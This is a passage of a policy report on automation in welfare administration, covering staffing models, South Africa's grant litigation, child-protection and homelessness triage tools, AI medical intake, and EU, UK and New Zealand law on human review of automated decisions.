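For example, if 100 people apply each day but staff have time for only 90 after renewals, ten people a day must eventually give up, because otherwise the queue would keep growing. In one of the researchers' illustrations, 40% of people who hang up never call back, so for ten to give up each day, 25 must hang up, and the other 15 call again. If only 10% never call back, 100 people hang up each day and 90 call again, so the line is more crowded when applicants are more determined.

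A 10% shortage of staff can therefore produce as many failed calls as there are new applicants. The ten people who give up are a minimum estimate of the refusals, because others may keep calling but fail to get through within 30 days, and the state refuses them too. The model can't estimate how many people this happens to. In the model, adding enough staff to handle 95 new applicants instead of 90, an increase of less than 6%, would halve the number who give up.

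The researchers fitted the model to daily reports from four Missouri call centres between 2021 and 2023. About 54.5% of calls ended without the caller reaching anyone. One centre typically received about 2,900 calls a day. The model suggests that only about 620 of these came from new applicants, and most of the rest came from people calling again or renewing. Callers who got through to that centre typically waited almost two hours.

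Federal guidance refers agencies to a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that people who hang up never call back. The researchers compared the staff that each method would require for an average wait of less than a minute:

| Call centre | Actual staff | Needed under Erlang-A | Needed if people call back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 125 | 194 |
| 3 | 72 | 203 | 217 |
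| 4 | 51 | 58 | 58 |

Across the four centres, the standard formula gives 399 staff and the new model gives 521. Missouri had estimated that it needed just over 400, though for a slightly different target. If the state used the standard formula, as the researchers suspect, it could have hired everyone it thought it needed and still left many callers waiting. The formula fits the first centre especially badly, since callers there waited about four minutes even though, by the formula, the centre had more than twice the staff it needed.

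By the model's estimate, Missouri could also reach its target without more staff by cutting the time spent on each call by 75%, or by having people renew once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. A 75% cut would reduce a 22-minute call to less than six minutes, which could leave caseworkers too little time to notice a mistake. Less frequent renewals avoid that risk but may need a change in federal policy. Hiring is slow, partly because federal rules reserve eligibility work for staff hired through a merit system.

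Missouri's data did not record who was calling back, so the researchers had to assume how often people did, which makes the exact numbers uncertain. Their comparisons between options are more reliable than their estimates of waiting times.

### South Africa: a grant without caseworkers

South Africa removed officials from the initial decision on its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. The grant now pays about 8 million people R370 (about US$23) a month. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. Software compares their details with government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and checks how much money entered their bank accounts that month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) refuses the grant if more than R624 came in.

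The bank check counts deposits regardless of what the money was for. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to pass on to their mother. Her deposits are then over the limit, so she gets no grant that month. The databases are also often out of date, which causes other mistakes. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, cites a 2021 research report that estimated the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

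Applicants could appeal online to an independent tribunal, but they could not submit evidence they had not given with their application, and the application form had no place for extra evidence. The woman in the example could not have shown the tribunal where the R700 went. People on the tribunal could overturn a refusal, but the rules kept them from seeing the facts that would justify doing so.

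Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the organisations challenging the system said 99% of appeals failed. That figure is weak evidence about whether the first decisions were accurate, because the tribunal reviewed the same records that had led to the refusals.

Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the digital process to a fall in recipients from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new rules began. Those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the drop doesn't measure how many people lost the grant because of automation. The limit rose to R624 later that year after another lawsuit.

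In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only application, the bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He accepted that the government needed safeguards against fraud, but found that these kept out eligible people and served to save money. People applying for South Africa's other grants could get help at a SASSA office, and he saw no good reason to treat these applicants differently. He changed the regulations to let them apply at an office, and deleted the word "not" from the rule on appeals so that they could submit new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

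The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. A lawyer for SASSA and the social development department said that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people were on the system. He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. An appeal can fix the error only if the tribunal can consider the corrected information. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that judges asked why people who could not afford a phone could not get help at an office.

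The argument about paralysis is strongest against having officials examine every application. Reviewing only disputed refusals would take far fewer people. About 8.5 million of the 15 million were receiving the grant, leaving about 6.5 million who were not. If a tenth of those asked for a review in one month and each review took 15 minutes, SASSA would need about 1,200 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, but Britain uses about five times as many staff to review Universal Credit claims. The Treasury's estimate of R93 billion to R139 billion a year depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is not an estimate of what human review would cost.

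The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, an outside organisation that offers expertise (Wits University, *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, 2026). The court had not ruled by November 25, 2026 (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the judgment.

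### Medicaid's work requirements

American states will soon have to make a new kind of eligibility decision for millions of people. From January 2027, states that expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must generally require those aged 19 to 64 to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Earning at least $580 a month also counts. Parents of younger children and people with serious health problems are among those exempt. The federal government can extend the deadline to the end of 2028 for states making a good-faith effort to comply.

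If payroll records and other data available to the state don't show that a person meets the requirement or is exempt, the state sends a notice giving them 30 days to prove either one. People already on Medicaid keep their coverage during those 30 days. If the person doesn't provide proof in time, the state must refuse the application or end the coverage, although the person can ask for a hearing.

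Many states rely on vendors such as Deloitte to build and maintain their eligibility software, so their preparations depend partly on how quickly these companies can program the new rules. Better data matching would spare many people the paperwork. But wage records usually cover a whole quarter, as they did in Michigan's fraud system, so they may not show what someone earned in a particular month. They also miss volunteering, some self-employment and many health problems. People in those situations are the most likely to need an official's help.

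The number of staff a state needs depends heavily on how many people its data can confirm. Suppose 500,000 adults must meet the requirement, the state checks them twice a year, and a caseworker has a 22-minute call with each person the data can't confirm at each check. If the data confirm 70% of people, the calls take about 110,000 hours a year, or roughly 65 full-time staff. If the data confirm only 35%, the state needs about 140. States' automatic renewal rates vary widely, which suggests that some states will have to handle far more people individually than others.

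Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018. People could report their hours only online until the state added a phone option that December. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard found that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted appeared to already meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption. Many had not heard of the requirement or were unsure whether it applied to them, so better software alone would not have protected them.

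Renewing Medicaid every six months will add to the workload. In the Missouri model, more frequent renewals lengthen the queue and cause more people to give up. Missouri expanded Medicaid in 2021, and some of the call centres in the study also take Medicaid calls, so people trying to prove that they work could compete for the same staff as people applying for food aid.

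## Triage tools and the rationing of caseworkers' attention

Agencies rarely have enough staff to examine every case closely, so they must decide whom to help, visit or investigate first. Many administrators and operations researchers think skilled attention should go where it will make the most difference, whatever a person's income. Dividing that attention equally would waste it on cases that need almost none. Triage tools can help by summarising records that staff would take hours to read. Erin Dalton, director of human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, said that workers shouldn't have to make as many as 16,000 child-protection decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

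A caseworker's attention does not always help the neediest people most. Suppose a caseworker has one place in supported housing and two households that could take it. The place would cut the first household's chance of becoming homeless again from 80% to 70%, and the second's from 50% to 10%. The first household is worse off, but the place would help the second four times as much. Most triage tools measure need or risk, so staff have to judge how much difference their help would make.

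### How homelessness scoring works

American cities have far more homeless people than places in subsidised housing, and federal rules require them to set priorities with a standard assessment. For years many used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. A worker asks a single adult some two dozen questions about things like time spent homeless, emergency room visits and health, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 17. The usual guidance recommends permanent housing with support services for people who score 8 or more, temporary help with rent for those who score 4 to 7, and no housing help for those who score less than 4. People who hide an illness or drug use from a stranger get a lower score. Researchers also found that white people tended to score higher than Black people, and OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, later decided to phase it out.

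No single tool has replaced it. Some communities wrote their own questionnaires. Allegheny County switched in 2020 to a model that uses government records to predict harms such as a jail stay or frequent emergency room visits. The model spares people some intrusive questions, but the records may contain little about someone who has just arrived in the county.

Local rules determine who can override a ranking. Many communities hold case conferences, where staff from several agencies can argue that a score understates someone's need, for example because the questionnaire missed a serious medical condition. A homeless person therefore needs a caseworker who knows the relevant facts and will raise them.

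### When to make an exception

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) treat caseworkers' overrides as a limited resource. Too many may use up scarce housing or cause trouble with managers, so a caseworker has to choose when to make them.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and the caseworker has one place to give. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule, but only *K* times in *T* periods, and an override is useful only if the other household would benefit more:

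*gain from an override = improvement for the better-off household − improvement for the worse-off household (or zero, if this is negative)*

The model assumes that how badly off a household is says nothing about how much the place would help it. The default rule therefore picks the household that would benefit more half the time, and in those periods an override gains nothing. In the others, the caseworker has to compare the gain with the value of saving the override. With *k* overrides left, the best policy is to use one only if:

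*gain now ≥ expected value of the remaining periods with k overrides − expected value with k − 1 overrides*

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use within two weeks. Each week, there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain two months of stable housing and a 25% chance that it would gain ten. Saving the override for the second week gains an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 months, so in the first week the caseworker should use it for a ten-month gain but not for a two-month one.

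If every gain doubled, the value of waiting would double to six months and the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for many common distributions, scaling every gain by the same factor or adding the same amount to each doesn't change how often an ideal caseworker overrides the rule.

Whether a caseworker should save overrides for later depends on how unevenly the gains are spread. If a few cases bring enormous gains, such as preventing a death, the caseworker should save overrides for them. If most gains are similar, waiting is rarely worthwhile. In a simulation with five overrides and 20 periods, most overrides came towards the end when the distribution included rare, very large gains, but they were spread almost evenly when gains were similar.

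The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed homeless households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. They did not yet use a scoring tool, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to find the caseworkers' usual pattern. They counted any departure from that pattern as an override. The table shows how the odds of an override changed after more households than usual had moved out in the previous week:

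| Departures in the previous week | Odds of giving shelter when the pattern suggested transitional housing | Odds of giving transitional housing when the pattern suggested shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 more from transitional housing | 19% lower | 10% higher (not statistically significant at the 5% level) |
| 5.7 more from emergency shelter | 16% higher | 16% lower |

Caseworkers used overrides in favour of whichever type of housing had space, so a household's chance of getting one depended partly on who had moved out that week. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal budget year begins. Using overrides early in the week and the budget year fits the model if most gains are similar, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing, or a build-up of difficult cases over the weekend,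 could also explain the pattern.

This is limited support for the model. The caseworkers had no fixed number of overrides, and the data don't show how much each household gained from its placement. The study therefore suggests that caseworkers ration exceptions, but not that they give them to the people who would benefit most.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has used a triage tool for child-protection calls since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, the tool plays no part in decisions about reports of abuse or severe neglect, because the law requires an investigation of those reports.

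The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. If the score is 18 or higher and the home has a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence their conclusions about the family.

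Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use and as supporting professional judgement without replacing it. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have adopted similar tools.

An investigation puts a family under a caseworker's scrutiny, which may protect a child but can also frighten innocent parents. The screener's decision is a form of human review because it can stop a high score from leading to an investigation, but parents generally can't take part in it. Grimon and Mills (2025) write in *Better Together?* that families in a Colorado county with a similar tool often never learned about a report if staff decided to take no action.

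### Why poorer families leave more data

The Allegheny tool draws on a county data warehouse that held more than 640 million records on about a million people in 2017, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. The records covered 29 types of service, including public benefits, mental health care, drug treatment and jail. The tool therefore has far more data on families who use public services than on those who pay privately for services such as therapy (Lévesque's example).

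Eubanks criticised the effect on poorer parents, but the tool can also harm children in richer families, because it may miss signs of danger that are absent from public records. The tool shows no score when it has too little information, which happened in 7.5% of reports in its first 17 months. In those cases, screeners relied only on their own judgement. Nobody has published those families' incomes, so it is unclear whether they were richer.

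### What happened when screeners disagreed

A software fault made it possible to check whether screeners noticed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. After the tool's launch, the fault made it miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the scores the tool should have shown.

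At the time, the tool labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory", although a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underscored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the screeners had good reasons for their choices.

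The screeners did better than the bail judges discussed earlier, probably because they had more information. They could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which did not contain the fault. They had also done the job before the tool existed. They still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

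The researchers also checked whether staff were more willing to make exceptions for better-off families. Among reports that should have been mandatory, investigation rates did not vary with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether screeners favour richer families, and it is reassuring. But neighbourhood poverty is only a rough guide to a family's income, and the test covers families the tool had already ranked as high-risk, not those who avoided a high score because their records were private.

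Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked whether screeners reduced racial differences in the tool's advice. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
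| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The middle row assumes that the county would investigate every child whom the researchers classed as high-risk, which would mean more investigations than the screeners ordered. If the county had used a stricter cut-off and investigated only the children with a mandatory label, the gap would have been smaller, at 11.7 points, but still larger than the screeners' own. The screeners therefore seem to have kept the tool from widening the racial gap, but overall the gap stayed about the same.

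The corrected data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, and in the second, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better.

An earlier version of Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) gives a more favourable result. According to the county's review, the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8 after the tool came into use. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

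Staff can also find it hard to override the tool. In interviews cited by the county's review, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They didn't know which facts the tool used or how much weight it gave each one. By contrast, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of staff discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, and found that caseworkers there ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match the tool.

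### A trial that redirected attention

The strongest evidence for the rationing view comes from Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also look up a risk score, which they were free to ignore. They investigated about 30% of the 4,681 reports.

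The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams sent investigators to children who were more likely to come to harm, without simply following the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them time searching a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They may also have considered where a visit would help, which the tool did not predict.

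Legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial of the algorithm without people, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed alone. They concluded that teams with the tool would probably do better than the algorithm alone, and that human judgement protected low-income and Hispanic children from extra investigations. These conclusions are encouraging, but unlike the fall in injuries, they rest on statistical modelling. The gap in harm between richer and poorer children also halved in the trial, although this result was not statistically significant at conventional levels.

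### Why better ranking can widen gaps

A more accurate tool can make differences between groups larger when there is little to hand out. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, express this as:

*ratio of the two groups' chances of selection ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)*

Here *t* is the score a person needs to be selected, which rises as places become scarcer; *ρ* is the ranking's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1; and *Δ* is the difference between the groups' average risk. The formula is an approximation for cases where the agency selects very few people.

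Suppose two groups of equal size have risk scores with the same spread, but the first group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the ranking is perfect and half of all people get help, those in the first group are about 1.5 times as likely to get it. If only 5% get help, they are about 2.9 times as likely. With a much less accurate ranking (*ρ* = 0.4) and the same 5% limit, the ratio falls back to about 1.5, because more of the places then depend on chance.

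Moon and colleagues think caseworkers' inconsistency accidentally protects groups that would otherwise get almost nothing. They found the expected pattern in data on 583 families from a Toronto child welfare agency. But they varied accuracy by adding random noise to the scores, so the result shows what the formula implies, not what happens when an agency improves its tool.

A widening gap isn't necessarily unfair. If the first group does need more help, a random element gives places to people who need them less. The effect on poorer families depends on what the agency is rationing. If they score higher, a more accurate tool gives them a larger share of scarce help in a housing programme but subjects them to more investigations in a fraud or child-protection system.

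### AI intake for homeless patients

Doctors' time is scarce too. Akido, a company that runs clinics and street medicine teams, uses software called ScopeAI to let each doctor cover more patients. According to LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, Akido's teams began using ScopeAI in homeless encampments in Los Angeles County in 2023 and had seen more than 5,000 patients there by early 2026.

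An outreach worker without medical training interviews the patient with a tablet or laptop. The software records the conversation, suggests further questions, and then proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reviews the result remotely, usually the same day, and can approve it, change it or arrange to see the patient. The report includes a treatment plan and a log of the reasons for it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, pays for the care.

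Akido says each street doctor can now handle about 350 patients, up from about 200. If doctors work the same hours, their average time per patient has fallen by about 43%. Much of that reduction may come from doctors doing less paperwork and asking fewer routine questions, but the figure doesn't show how long a doctor spends checking each report. A doctor who never meets the patient also depends heavily on what the software asked.

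Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, gives the example of a patient with scabies. The usual treatment is a shampoo or body wash, but this man had no shower, so Feldman prescribed pills and had to decide whether the man could keep the second dose safe for a week. Feldman doubts that the software's questions would cover such things, or that a doctor who had not seen the man's living conditions could make the decision. An outreach worker might notice the problem, but would have to report it to help the doctor.

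Akido reports that two-thirds of its homeless patients in Los Angeles see a provider on the day they enrol, 70% are still in the programme after six months, and emergency visits have fallen by 40% in some areas. It also says it can start patients on medication for opioid addiction within four hours. These results look good but are hard to interpret because they include no comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without Akido's software. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Akido also tested the software on 203,000 real patient encounters, but that test measured accuracy, not whether patients got better.

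Supporters argue that the alternative is often no care. In a survey of homeless Californians, nearly a quarter had gone without needed medical care in the previous six months, and only 39% had a primary care provider. For someone who hasn't seen a doctor in years, a same-day remote review is probably a large improvement. The argument is weaker for people whom Akido's doctors were already treating, since they may now get less of a doctor's time. Evaluating the rationing view requires knowing whether the extra patients gain more than the existing ones lose, which Akido's figures don't show.

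Patients who aren't poor also go through AI intake. Akido, which accepts private insurance, now uses ScopeAI across its 100 clinics in California, New York City and Rhode Island, according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S*. Massachusetts's largest hospital chain, Mass General Brigham, offers an AI-supported service to patients who can't find a primary care doctor. One woman who requested a video appointment chatted with the software for about ten minutes as a step towards speaking to a doctor, the health magazine POZ reports. But in Akido's street programme, a doctor may approve treatment without speaking to the patient.

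### Who decides how much attention there is

Within one programme, the rationing view defends unequal attention well. If a team can investigate only 30% of reports, it should choose them by need, not by lottery or by who complains most. Ranking people by need can also reduce the advantage of those who know how to appeal, because nobody has to ask for a place in the ranking. The Larimer trial shows that choosing better which reports to investigate can protect children without more investigations.

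But the argument assumes a fixed number of staff. It can help decide which of a street doctor's 350 patients should be seen first, but it doesn't explain why the doctor has 350. HMRC's compliance managers look after about 150 wealthy taxpayers each. The jobs are too different for this comparison to show that either caseload is wrong, but no triage tool compares the two groups' needs, because each tool ranks only the people in its own programme. Legislators and senior managers decide how many staff each programme gets, and an agency that applied the rationing view consistently would have to ask whether an extra hour of skilled attention would do more good elsewhere.

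## What the law now requires, and for whom

Legislators decide when a person has to be involved in a decision, but they seldom tell an agency how long the reviewer should spend on a case. Their rules differ in whom they cover, what the reviewer must do and whether anyone has to ask for the review. For someone living on benefits, it also matters whether payments continue during the review.

### The EU's limit on fully automated decisions

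Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, as refusing a benefit does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the outcome. Asking is free, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

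Benefits agencies are more likely to use the third exception, because they act under legislation rather than contracts. The national law must then include "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as one of these measures, but each country decides the details. Someone whose bank refuses an online loan therefore has a clearer right to human intervention than someone whose benefits agency refuses a claim.

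The word "solely" leaves another gap, since it allows the token signatures that Green criticised. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that benefits staff almost always follow, but a claimant would have to find out how heavily staff relied on it.

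The GDPR may change. Member states were still negotiating amendments in April 2026, when officials circulated a revised text of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that assist officials without replacing them. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits", a passage that Nowak (2026) quotes in *AllotNet*, a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid. Four articles matter most to claimants:

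- **Article 14:** Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay alert to automation bias.
- **Article 26:** The agency must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell claimants that it is using the system.
- **Article 27:** Before first using the system, the agency must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, including how staff will oversee it and how people can complain.
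- **Article 86:** People whom a decision harms can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles gives a claimant a right to have the decision reviewed. An official who oversees the system may never look at the claimant's case, and an explanation helps only if someone is willing to act on the claimant's reply to it.

The Act's strictest human check applies to AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A benefits agency doesn't need this confirmation to stop a payment.

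Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The delay covers Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed, so it is unclear whether a claimant can use it before December 2027.

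Older systems have even longer to comply. If an agency or company lawfully put a system into use before the deadline, others can install the same model later without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. Under the original Act, public authorities had until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

The amendments also lightened some duties. Agencies can reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment in the one that Article 27 requires, and employers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of "AI literacy", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

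Even in 2028, the Act won't cover some of the systems that have harmed claimants most. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme that averaged income as Robodebt did would probably fall outside it.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since early 2026, organisations have generally been free to let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency would therefore need a stronger legal basis to automate refusals of a disability benefit than to automate refusals of Child Benefit.

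Anna Dent, who writes the newsletter Digital Welfare State, objected to this approach while the bill was before Parliament, arguing that the need for a human decision-maker should depend on how much harm a mistake could cause, not on the kind of data involved. The Child Benefit errors support her argument, because flight records are not sensitive data in the legal sense, but a wrong one could cost a family months of payments.

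In another respect, the new law may help claimants. Its safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement", so an agency should not be able to avoid them by having someone sign it unread. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers should have the authority and competence to overrule the software, and should consider facts beyond its recommendation. Suspensions like HMRC's in 2025 might fail that test, but a claimant would struggle to prove it because HMRC denied that they were automated. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation, which could make the test stricter or looser.

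Besides using data protection law, British claimants can ask for Mandatory Reconsideration and appeal to the tribunal. Both are free and available whether or not software made the decision, but neither generally restores a stopped benefit while the claimant waits.

### New Zealand's general power to automate

In May 2026, New Zealand passed one of the broadest laws on welfare automation. Parliament passed it under urgency, so the public had no chance to comment at a select committee, 1News reported in *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision" under the welfare legislation. An earlier power, from 2023, covered little more than child support payments. The ministry said it would not use generative AI for these decisions.

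The disclosure statement for the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) describes software that continues a person's benefit at a yearly review if they confirm that nothing has changed, and suspends it if they don't reply in time. The software also removes a child from a parent's payments when the child turns 18, unless the parent shows that the child is still dependent and in education. Staff deal with people who report a change. The ministry cancels most benefits after eight weeks without a reply.

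Automation has advantages here. The Winter Energy Payment helps more than 900,000 people with heating bills, and they receive it without applying. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. The statement also cites research in which some young Māori mothers described the stress and stigma of asking for support face to face, which fits Huq's argument that people may prefer an impersonal system.

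In the same document, the ministry accepts that some disabled people may struggle to answer a review in time. It had not consulted Māori on the proposals, although Māori are overrepresented among benefit recipients. It also blacked out much of its explanation of the legal problem the law was meant to solve, so the public can't judge whether a narrower power would have been enough.

### New Zealand's promise of a human reviewer

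New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development makes unusually detailed promises to people who challenge its automated decisions. *Modernising our processes*, from its benefits service, Work and Income, says a person will always carry out the review, case by case. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* says the ministry must provide an easily accessible way to challenge a decision and tell each affected person how to use it. Reviewers must have the power to correct the decision and to consider facts beyond those the software used.

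These rules cover access, authority and, to a large extent, information. The person has to request the review. The rules don't set a deadline for it or a minimum time for examining a case, and they don't require payments to continue until the review ends.

CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the Standard is a ministry document, which the ministry can change whenever it likes. This is partly right. Under New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, the ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before changing the Standard, but it doesn't need their agreement. The bill requires the Standard to address "human oversight" but doesn't define it. The ministry's chief executive can also approve exceptions. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported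 the added safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power.

CCS Disability Action also points out that the government promised to automate only "straightforward" decisions, a word with no fixed meaning in the law. It adds that many disabled people lack the support to challenge a decision even if they know that software made it. It asks the ministry to leave disability-related decisions to people until the Law Commission finishes its review of automated decisions across government and its safeguards become law.

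The organisation also argues that a system designed to save money will tend to refuse people. The governing National Party replies in *Improving welfare system efficiency* that the law doesn't change who is eligible. But a government can still spend less if eligible people fail to respond. The ministry expects the new process for 18-year-olds to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years, and some of that could come from parents who were still entitled to the money but missed the letter.

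People also need to know that software was involved. The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025), released in May, counted 33 processes that used automated decision-making. That October, the ministry's website listed two, according to the ministry's reply to an information request (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). The two counts may use different definitions of a process, but the gap is large. The Standard now requires the ministry to publish which decisions it automates.

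### The payment errors of 2026

New Zealand's yearly reviews had already gone wrong by the time the new law took effect. They began in March 2026 under an earlier law, also passed under urgency, and will eventually cover about 330,000 people a year. By September the ministry had carried out about 137,000. It then admitted that it had suspended payments to people who had done everything it asked, according to Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026):

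| Who was affected | People | Back payment |
|---|---|---|
| People on a main benefit | 2,460 | NZ$390 on average |
| People receiving only or mainly supplementary help, such as with rent | 11,990 | NZ$140 on average |
| Pensioners receiving the Winter Energy Payment | 16,270 | up to NZ$301 |

The pensioners lost their payments because the ministry had left an exemption out of the legislation. The other errors came from a backlog. Staff had to examine reported changes in circumstances, and about 80% of the people who replied reported one, whereas the ministry had expected a third to do so. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped some email alerts from going out. Staff had to go through 51,000 files individually to find out whom the backlog had affected.

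Crimp (2026) reported in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had apologised. In *Greens call on Upston to front up over welfare cuts* (2026), the Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March blamed urgency and automated decision-making. The ministry's summary of its findings does not mention automation. The two accounts may be compatible, since the ministry had described suspending payments to people who don't reply as a task for software. If the software treated an unread reply as no reply, it would stop the payment even if the person had answered promptly.

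The union for public servants blamed job cuts. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warned that the ministry no longer had enough staff to monitor automation. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the backlog supports its point about staffing. A promise that a person will review every challenge depends on having enough staff, and the ministry had badly misjudged how many it needed to read the forms.

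### Australia's reforms after Robodebt

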